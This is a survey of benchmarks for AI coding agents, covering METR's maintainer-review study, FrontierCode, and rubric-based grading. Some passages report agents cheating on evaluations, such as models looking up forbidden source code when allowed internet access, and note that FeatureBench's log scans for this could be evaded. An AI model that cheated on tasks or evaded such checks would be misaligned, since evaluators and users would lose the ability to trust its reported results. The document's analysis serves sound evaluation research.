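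Hiding the tests may hurt an agent less when it can check its work another way. In ProgramBench, the agent can compare its program with the original. On Vals AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 passes at least 95% of the hidden tests for 130 of the 200 programs.

### Libraries that models may remember

Researchers choose well-known projects because these have good tests, so an agent that rebuilds one may be recalling part of it from training. Zhao and colleagues checked for this in Commit0 by measuring how many ten-token sequences the generated code shares with the original. This detects copied passages, but it misses cases where a model remembers how a library behaves and reproduces that behavior in new code.

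Zhou and colleagues found that pass rates on FeatureBench hardly depended on when developers first added the test file. If remembering code from training helped models a lot, they should do better on older features. But all the files date from May 2022 or later, and models may have seen most of them in training, so the comparison is only weak evidence against memorization.

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by making agents write each program in a different language from the original, where remembered code is less useful. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, and stayed about the same for the others. Most of the models therefore don't seem to depend on reproducing the original code, although knowing what SQLite does would help in any language.

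Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. FeatureBench allows internet access but forbids visiting the project's own pages, and it scans agents' logs for signs that they read an installed copy of the library. The published search patterns match the `cat` command and messages about reading files, so the scan could miss an agent that opened the files another way.

ProgramBench blocks internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed it in an experiment but still forbade cheating, a panel of nine model judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, mostly for looking up source code. These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the stronger models, but they are high enough to justify blocking access whenever the original code is public.

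Both problems are smaller for a company with private code, which the model is unlikely to have seen. The company can remove a feature from its own project, run an agent without internet access, and grade the result with the tests it already has. FeatureBench's tools automate most of the preparation for Python projects.

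## METR's study: project maintainers as graders

Most of the graders described so far run the code and check what it does. In a study published in March 2026, METR instead asked project maintainers whether they would merge patches from AI agents. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### How the maintainers reviewed patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each review went like this:

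1. METR removed stray debugging files from the patch and submitted it as a pull request to a private copy of the project, as the code stood before the original fix.
2. It told the maintainer that the patch had passed an automated grader, but not who had written it.
3. The maintainer read the patch on GitHub, as in an ordinary review, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR asked for the usual standards with one exception, which was to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.
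4. The maintainer gave the main reason for any refusal and rated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

Maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, so METR spread them over separate rounds. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR's sample sizes for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, and the other 31 match the number of failing patches it used for a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches for the 95 tasks, or about half. They knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but not that the projects had already merged those.

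### Correcting for reviewer noise

The maintainers accepted 68% of the reference patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all the reference patches pass the tests.

This correction rests on an assumption about the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose that a share *g* of a model's patches deserves to be merged, and that maintainers accept a good patch with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*. Then

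raw rate = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*

*g* = (raw rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

METR's correction assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches (*a* = 0.68) and no bad ones (*b* = 0). If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. Maintainers do let some faults through. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests merged in the same projects.

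The 68% is also rough. With 47 patches, its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Each patch had only one reviewer, so the study can't separate chance disagreement from a change in the project's standards since the original merge. METR has some evidence that many refusals were close calls, since the maintainers rated the average reference patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

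### The size of the gap

The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the correction, and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers therefore refused about 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or a little over 40% after the correction. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, puts the share refused at half to two thirds, depending on the model, which fits the uncorrected figures.

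Using the ends of the interval around the 68% in the same calculation still gives a gap of between 16 and 30 points. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This reduced the uncorrected gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so refusals of nearly finished patches account for only about a third of that gap.

METR then looked at whether the gap was growing. The table's last column shows how much more slowly acceptance rates rose than test scores, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

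| Patches included | Average gap, in points | Slower growth, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, before correction | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| All, after correction | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Only models that led at their release | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 ± 5.2 | 23.7 ± 10.5 |

The gap appears in all three projects. The evidence that it is growing is much weaker, because the difference in growth nearly disappears among the leading models and reverses for scikit-learn. Pytest's unusually large gap may reflect its single reviewer more than the project.

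METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

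### Why maintainers refused passing patches

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality (for example, verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards), breaking other code, and failing at its core function (not resolving the issue, or having bugs). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to core function failures. If the maintainers were right, those patches are false passes of the kind that UTBoost and SWE-ABS look for with extra tests.

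The reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 had about as many passing patches as Claude Opus 4 (61 and 60), but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

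METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller forerunner of the study, includes an example of two patches that do the same job in different ways. The task, from the stdlib-js library, was to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji. The human solution calls a separate function to count the visible characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its own helper to find every boundary between characters and added checks on the type of each argument. Both versions return "hel" for the first three characters of "hello", so a test of that result can't help a maintainer choose between them.

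For that earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the model's patches and considered none ready to merge. Four had passed the human-written tests, and the staff estimated that these would take 26 minutes each to fix, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. The 2026 study did not count this against patches, so its acceptance rates may be higher than they would be in practice.

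### Patches that failed the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption by having maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found that only one of the issues (3.7%) had a valid patch that failed the tests. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results.

The check is small, though, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed, while OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 16% and left most of the benchmark unexamined. Valid patches that fail are probably concentrated in tasks with overly strict tests.

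About 42% of the patches in METR's study failed the tests. If maintainers had accepted 19% of those, the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. The assumption could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Differences from ordinary review

Maintainers reviewed the changes without continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each pull request. METR couldn't keep it running on old versions of the code. Maintainers had to rely on reading the code, which makes it easier to miss a bug or to suspect one that isn't there.

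The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Projects often merge a reference patch only after such a review, so comparing it with an agent's first draft favours the human patch. METR warns against reading the results as an equal comparison of people and AI. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

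Hiding the author matters because reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-generated version than the human one, and 21 were more willing. METR's maintainers may still have recognised some AI patches by their style, or remembered a reference patch that their project had merged, either of which would make the models look worse.

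Records of real merges avoid the artificial setting, but they don't work well as grades. In five repositories examined by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. But someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's, so nearly all the difference comes from people merging their own work. Refusals can be just as uninformative. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they marked as slop without comment or review.

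### A reanalysis, and newer models

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* refits METR's acceptance rates. It leaves out one model at a time, fits a curve to the other four and measures how well the curve predicts the omitted model's rate. A constant rate had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by a single step upwards in late 2024 (0.0117) and METR's rising line (0.0129). The post concludes that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year.

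Five models are too few to support that conclusion. One unusual model can greatly change the slope of a line fitted to so few points, so a constant often predicts best even when there is a real trend. The five also come from two companies and include both flagship and cheaper models, so their release order is a poor guide to how capable each was meant to be.

Newer models are well ahead of the ones in the study. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that on METR's own software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, wrote on X that with capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold gap would close quickly. That holds only if code quality improves about as fast as the ability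 to pass tests, and METR's trend data are too noisy to establish that it does.

METR doesn't seem to have repeated the study. Its index of shorter research updates, *Notes*, lists no second round up to November 2026. The 24-point gap therefore covers only models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could be much smaller or larger for newer models.

### What maintainers' reviews cost

Maintainers can grade a patch that has no usable tests and judge things that tests rarely measure, such as whether the code is easy to follow. But their time is scarce. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests in Apache DataFusion, a database project, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The project has since changed how it reviews such work, so a maintainer's verdict from 2026 may not be comparable with one from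 a few years later. Running the tests first saves some time, and in METR's study it cut the number of patches to review from about 475 to 265.

When reviewers disagree, a study needs more patches to tell two agents apart. Suppose 50% of one agent's patches deserve merging and 60% of another's. With reviewers who made no mistakes, a study would need about 390 patches per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With reviewers who accepted only 68% of good patches, it would need about 790. METR had at most 95 patches per model, which is enough to detect a 24-point gap but not to rank two similar models.

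Even if three maintainers judged each patch independently and the majority decided, they would accept only 76% of good patches, and this would take three times as much reviewing. Having maintainers write down their merge standards in advance, as the benchmark FrontierCode does, may work better because every patch would have to meet the same requirements.

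## FrontierCode: maintainers' merge standards turned into checks

Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark FrontierCode in June 2026, citing METR's findings as one reason. For FrontierCode, maintainers wrote down their requirements before seeing any agent's work. The maintainers in METR's study instead judged each patch as it reached them, and they sometimes rejected patches that their own projects had merged.

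More than 20 developers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects that they maintain, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Each task took over 40 hours to create, so the set took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Some tasks began as a chain of pull requests and others as free-form requests. The agent gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

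### Six kinds of check

Each criterion uses one of six methods:

| Method | What the grader does | The patch meets the criterion if |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | Copies test files into the project, runs them, then removes them | every test passes |
| Shell command | Runs a command, such as the project's build or style checker | the command reports no error |
| Agent's tests on the old code | Runs the tests the agent wrote on the project as it was before the patch | the tests fail |
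| Adapted tests | Has a language model fit prepared tests to the submitted code, then runs them | the adapted tests pass |
| Scope limits | Checks where the changes are and how large they are | they stay within the limits |
| Model review | Has a language model read the diff with a written question in mind | the model's score reaches a threshold |

The third method checks the quality of the agent's own tests, which METR told its maintainers to ignore. A test that passes on the old code can't have detected the bug, because the bug was still there. Failing on the old code is weaker evidence of a good test when the task is to add something new, because any test that calls a new function will fail on code that lacks it, even if the test never checks the result. Running the agent's tests on a few plausible but wrong patches, like the ones SWE-ABS generates, would be a stricter check.

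Adapted tests are meant to prevent false rejections. A tool called mutagent has a language model edit the tests, or sometimes the application, so that superficial differences such as function names don't cause failures. In the pylint task, the model could replace `get_annotation` in the test file with whatever name the patch uses for its helper.

The model has to decide which differences are superficial, and it may decide wrongly. In django-16667, where the inherited test requires the string "0-0-0", changing the expected value would have been right, but the same kind of edit could hide a real bug in another task. Letting the model edit the application is even riskier, since it might repair the patch it is helping to grade. Lu and colleagues call the resulting tests deterministic, which is true once the edits are in place, but a model may edit the same test differently on another run. They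 don't report how often a wrong patch passes after adaptation, which could be measured by running the tool on deliberately broken patches.

Scope limits come in three forms. Some list the files a patch may change, must leave alone or must delete. Others cap the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code or the number of files. The third form uses a model to read the diff and judge finer distinctions, such as whether a change stays inside one function. A size cap works only if its author correctly predicted how long a good solution can be.

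A model reviews what the other checks don't cover, mainly readability and design. Lu and colleagues prefer tests wherever a test is enough, and they don't report how often the model's verdicts match the maintainer's.

### One failed blocker gives zero

Each task's author marks every criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker and gives it a weight. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

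If the blockers carry 70% of the weight, a patch that meets all the blockers but nothing else scores 70%, while a patch that misses one small blocker scores zero even if it meets everything else. ExpertCrowd-SWE would only cap the second patch's score.

Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocker. Cognition (2026) announced on X in June that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% on the full set of tasks and a score of 53.8%. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives an average score of about 93% for the attempts that passed. Failed blockers therefore lowered the score by about 42 points, and non-blocking criteria by only about four. At least for this model, the score depends almost entirely on which criteria the maintainers chose as blockers.

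### Two versions of a warning

One such choice comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints messages to standard error with the prefix "warning:", whether or not the user has asked for detailed output. It must then use the function for every warning in the project.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function:

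```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them, but the second fails a blocker and scores zero.

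This is a practical problem because if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the remaining lines will still appear on the screen. The task description asks the agent to "encapsulate all warning logs", which means handling them in one place. A maintainer who asked for this change would therefore be enforcing the request, not just a personal preference.

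It is unclear whether a problem that takes a few lines to fix should decide the entire score. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a comment, the contributor would make the fix, and the project would merge the patch the same day. Under FrontierCode's rule, the patch gets the same score as an empty one. Another maintainer of the same project might also merge the patch as is and clean it up later.

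The best check would be to grade patches that the projects merged, as METR did with its 47 reference patches. Cognition hasn't published such a result, but there is a hint that many merged patches would fall short. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which announced the current version, the reference solution differed from the project's own pull request in 60% of the original tasks and differs in 80% of the new ones. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged code, and in one case an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. Other differences may reflect only changes to the task. But if the merged versions fail blockers, the benchmark measures a higher standard than the one those projects apply day to day.

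### Cheats, alternatives and graded solutions

Before Cognition accepted a task, its authors had to test their own grading criteria. They tried to get a passing score with a wrong or unfinished patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. They also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, and if it failed, the criteria were too rigid. Devin looked for other ways to cheat.

Most ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks have no valid alternative, so FrontierCode improves on it by making one a routine step, though the person who writes the alternative also wrote the criteria. Cognition's researchers ran a better test by solving a random subset of the tasks to see whether the instructions were clear and the grading fair. Lu and colleagues don't give the size of the subset or the results.

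Each author then wrote four solutions of different quality, with target scores spread from 0 to 100%. This tests whether the weights rank better work above worse work in the author's judgment, but not whether a second maintainer would rank the four in the same order. The scoring rule limits how evenly the scores can spread, since no patch can score between zero and the combined weight of the blockers.

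After that, an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed the task, and most tasks went back for revision more than once.

### What the 81% figure measures

Lu and colleagues use the 81% figure for two different claims. In their summary, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later, they say it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and they count false rejections as misclassifications too.

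Both claims rest on an "analysis of agent trajectories", the records of what agents did in each run. A chart beside the second claim gives false positive and false negative rates by benchmark, so Cognition evidently measured both kinds of error. Lu and colleagues don't make clear which kind the 81% refers to, and they don't say how many runs they examined or who or what decided that a verdict was wrong.

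The difference is large. Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, described earlier, put false passes at 8.5% of runs and false rejections at 24%. Starting from those figures:

- If false passes fell by 81% and false rejections stayed the same, total errors would fall from 32.5% to 25.6%, a reduction of only 21%.
- If total errors fell by 81%, they would come to 6.2% of runs. All of these could be false passes, and the false positive rate would then be only 27% lower.

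Both claims can be true of SWE-Bench Pro only if false rejections fell by 81% too.

The result also depends on what counts as a wrong patch. Lu and colleagues define a false positive as a wrong solution that the grader accepts, which suggests they looked at whether the code works. If they counted working patches that a maintainer would reject, SWE-Bench Pro would do badly because its tests weren't designed to detect them. Without the underlying rates and a description of the labelling, the 81% isn't good evidence that FrontierCode's verdicts are more reliable than those of other benchmarks.

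Lu and colleagues also call FrontierCode's ranking the most accurate available. Even a perfect grader could produce a poor ranking from too few tasks, and the scores Cognition presented first at the launch came from 50 tasks.

### The first scores, in June 2026

Cognition reported results for three overlapping sets of tasks. It ran each model five times at every reasoning setting, which controls how long the model reasons, and used the results from the best one.

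| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended (all 150) | 51.8% | 37% |
| Main (the hardest 100) | 34.3% | 16% |
| Diamond (the hardest 50) | 13.4% | 3.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three sets, and Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

Because the sets overlap, we can estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, which are the ones outside Main, and Kimi K2.6 about 79%. These figures are approximate because the best setting may have differed between sets. So the leading models could already meet maintainers' written standards on a third of the tasks, and the 13.4% applies to the hardest ones. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked difficulty. If they used the models' own scores, Diamond's results are low partly because its tasks were selected for low scores.

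With 50 tasks, a score of 13.4% has a standard error of up to about five percentage points, depending on how similar the five runs on each task are. The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Diamond is therefore uncertain.

Version 1.1 addressed agents that look up the answer. Runs that Cognition flags for unfair internet use now score zero, but ordinary internet use is still allowed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

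### FrontierCode 2.0 and unstated requirements

Cognition released version 2.0 on October 27, 2026. It covers 55% more repositories and adds kinds of work including security patches and performance improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, and tasks have 43% more blockers.

Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated conditions for correct code that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the project. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough agent fixes both.

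Most engineers would want that. But OpenAI's auditors counted an unstated requirement as a flaw in SWE-Bench Pro when a solver could not reasonably have inferred it. The two cases differ only in whether a solver could reasonably infer the requirement, and whoever wrote the criterion is badly placed to judge that because they already know about the second bug. It would be fairer to give the same request to several programmers and count how many find the second bug.

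Thoroughness can also conflict with scope. An agent that fixes a third copy of the bug, which the author overlooked, may exceed a limit on files or lines. An agent that notices the second bug may choose to mention it and let the user decide. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) points out that the criteria in both versions judge only the patch, so the agent would get no credit for mentioning the bug.

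Cognition's announcement compares eight models on the two versions, each at its best reasoning setting:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
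| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Some of the drop follows from the scoring rule. If a patch had a 95% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, it would meet all ten of ten blockers 60% of the time and all 14 of 14 blockers 49% of the time. A model's score can therefore fall by about ten points even if no single requirement gets harder.

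The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from under 11 points to nearly 28. Cognition says this separates tiers of capability more clearly, and stresses how poorly models infer what users leave unsaid. But its own figures suggest that harder tasks could be enough to explain the gap. Cognition's example of a benchmark with fully specified instructions is Terminal-Bench 4, which consists of command-line tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% on it and SWE-2 scores 27.3%, a gap of 30.6 points, compared with 19 on FrontierCode 2.0. Publishing separate scores for the thoroughness criteria would show how much of the difference comes from unstated requirements.

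### Private tasks and a company with a product to sell

Cognition writes FrontierCode's tasks, runs the tests and uses the results to advertise its own model, SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1, which is within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a 64% lower cost. Cognition does not plan to release the tasks, though it offers to evaluate other developers' models. Epoch AI also lists the scores, but it copies them from Cognition's leaderboard.

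Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for models to memorise the solutions, but outsiders can't check the reference patches the way Kim checked DeepSWE's. The criterion in the `LOG_WARNING()` example is one of the few that outsiders can debate.

The published scores give little sign that Cognition trained SWE-2 to do well on its own benchmark. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, which added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1. It added about as much on benchmarks from other organisations, with gains of 4.5 points on DeepSWE and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. The gain was 6.2 points on FrontierCode 2.0, which came out seven weeks after the model. Cognition published the 2.0 results even though they moved SWE-2 from third place among the eight models to sixth.

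## Agentic rubrics: scoring a patch without running it

Each FrontierCode task took over 40 hours to create, and many of its checks need a working copy of the project. A company that wants to compare agents on its own code may have neither the time nor a build that still works for old commits. Agentic rubrics take less work and score a patch without running it. One language model explores the repository and writes a list of requirements, and a second model reads each patch and decides which requirements the patch meets.

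Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, the data company behind SWE-Bench Pro, introduced the method in January 2026 in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They used the rubrics to pick the best of several patches. In November, Gerek and colleagues at the company Faros AI tested whether the same kind of rubric could be used to measure and compare agents.

### From repository to score

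Both versions have two stages:

1. An agent opens the repository as it stood before the fix, reads the request, looks up the relevant code and writes yes-or-no criteria. It gives each criterion a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have).
2. A model judge gets the request, the patch and the criteria, but no tools and no access to the repository. It marks each criterion as met or unmet.

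The criteria fall under four headings. *File changes* covers whether the patch edits the right places and little else. *Fit to the request* covers whether it meets the issue's requirements. *Integrity* covers side effects such as weakened tests or needless new dependencies. *Runtime behaviour* covers what the code will do when it runs, as far as a reader can tell.

If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *sᵢ* is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

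*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The following four criteria, in shortened form, come from the nine that Faros AI's agent wrote for django-16667, the task in which an enormous year crashed a date field:

| Criterion | Heading | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the overflow error to those the code already catches | File changes | 3 |
| An enormous year no longer crashes the field | Fit to the request | 3 |
| Valid dates still come back as formatted dates | Runtime behaviour | 2 |
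| Existing tests are as strict as before | Integrity | 1 |

A patch could check the size of the year first, so that the error never occurs. It would miss the first criterion and meet the others, scoring (3 + 2 + 1) / 9 = 0.67 on these four alone. The patch works, but it loses a third of the credit for using a different approach. A rubric can therefore be too strict in the same way as an inherited test, although the patch still earns partial credit.

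The formula has no blockers, so it can also score a patch too high. A patch that leaves the crash in place but meets the other three criteria would get the same 0.67.

### Choosing the best of sixteen patches

Raghavendra and colleagues had two small open-weight models attempt each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks 16 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric for each task, GPT-5 scored the 16 patches, and the patch with the highest score was chosen. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing from the same patches, by how often the chosen patch passed the inherited tests.

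| Way of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Model judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| A passing patch whenever there is one | 51.4% | 65.6% |

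With Qwen3-32B, always choosing the best patch would gain 28.8 points over choosing at random. The rubrics gained 18.0 of those points (63%), and the judge without a rubric gained 14.5 (50%). With Qwen3-Coder, the shares were 56% and 41%. Most of the gain therefore comes from having a capable model read the patches, and the rubric adds another 3.5 to 4 points.

Exploring the repository accounts for some of the improvement. When Claude wrote the criteria from the request alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, and with Qwen3-32B the rubric did slightly worse than the plain judge. In one task, Claude wrote without seeing the repository that the patch should target the code that handles relational operators in the parser. After looking at the code, it wrote that the patch should add a `visit_Compare` method to the class `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. A judge can check the second version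 against a diff much more easily, but a patch that handles comparisons somewhere else would fail it.

Raghavendra and colleagues also checked whether a low rubric score reveals real faults in patches that pass the tests. For a subset of 100 tasks, they asked GPT-5 to classify the criteria failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 rated 54% of these failures as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It rated the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because the criterion demanded one particular solution or repeated another criterion. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own judgments. The 54% figure is a weak basis for trusting a rubric over a test.

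Some of the faults are clearly real, though. In matplotlib-26291, saving a figure with a small inset plot crashed when the user asked for tight margins. One patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero whenever the drawing component was missing. It passed the inherited tests, but the layout code ignored the inset, so the inset could end up in the wrong place in the saved image. The patch failed the rubric's criteria on the inset's position and size.

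### Faros AI's validation

To choose among patches for one task, a rubric only has to put them in the right order. To compare agents across many tasks, its scores need a more stable meaning, and Gerek and colleagues adapted the method with this in mind. They instructed the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. The agent learns nothing about the reference patch except its length, which sets the approximate number of criteria:

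*N* = min(60, round(8 + *L*/12))

Here *L* is the number of changed lines, so a seven-line fix gets about nine criteria and a 120-line change gets 18. A team writing criteria for a task nobody had done yet would need another rule, because there would be no changed lines to count. The judge, GPT-5.4, doesn't see the weights, so they can't influence its verdicts.

They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified and compared the scores with the test results. Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single task, it is the probability that a randomly chosen resolved patch scores higher than a randomly chosen unresolved one, with ties counting as half. If two resolved patches score 0.9 and 0.7 and two unresolved ones score 0.8 and 0.4, the resolved patch scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random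 scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The mean was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both resolved and unresolved patches, with a 95% interval of 0.805 to 0.847. This means a resolved patch scored higher than an unresolved one about five times in six. The scores ordered the patches perfectly in 109 tasks and did no better than chance in 35.

Gerek and colleagues had tuned the agent's instructions using test results from 85 of the 500 tasks. The mean on the remaining tasks was slightly higher, at 0.838, so the tuning doesn't seem to have inflated the result.

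A more serious concern is that the models may have memorised the original fixes. To check this, Gerek and colleagues split the resolved patches by how closely their code resembled the reference patch. The mean AUROC was 0.872 for the similar patches and 0.763 for the others. The rubrics can therefore still identify good patches that differ from the reference, but less well, and these are the patches for which a substitute for inherited tests would be most useful.

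### Why reference patches average only 0.814

The reference patches passed every test, but their average rubric score was 0.814. Only 11.8% met every criterion, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. A patch could have lost a point for any of three reasons, and the scores alone can't show how common each one is.

A rubric may include a criterion that a correct patch doesn't need to meet. In django-16667, two criteria required the code to return the same fallback text for an enormous year as for other malformed dates. The reference patch returns "0-0-0" instead, so it lost 5 of 22 points and scored 0.773. Across all tasks, reference patches scored lowest on file changes, averaging 0.750, which suggests that the agent often guessed wrong about where the change had to go.

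The reference patch may also lack something desirable. In django-10914, the request was to set a default permission for uploaded files, and the reference patch changes one line of a settings file. Three criteria, worth 5 of the 21 points, required updates to documentation and tests, so the one-line fix can't score above 0.76. SWE-bench stores the original tests separately from the reference patch, so the reference patch will fail any criterion that requires new tests. Gerek and colleagues had told the agent to give such criteria a weight of at most 1, but two of these three had a weight of 2.

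Finally, the judge may simply be wrong, as it was for other patches in the same task.

The highest realistic score varies between tasks, so a team can't treat every patch above a fixed score, such as 0.8, as acceptable. If a task has a reference patch, scoring it with the rubric at least gives a point of comparison.

### A new rubric changes scores more than a new judgement

Gerek and colleagues measured two sources of noise on 400 patches from 100 tasks. When the judge scored the same patch five times with the same rubric, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.020. When the agent wrote three separate rubrics for the same task, the standard deviation across rubrics was 0.081, about four times as large.

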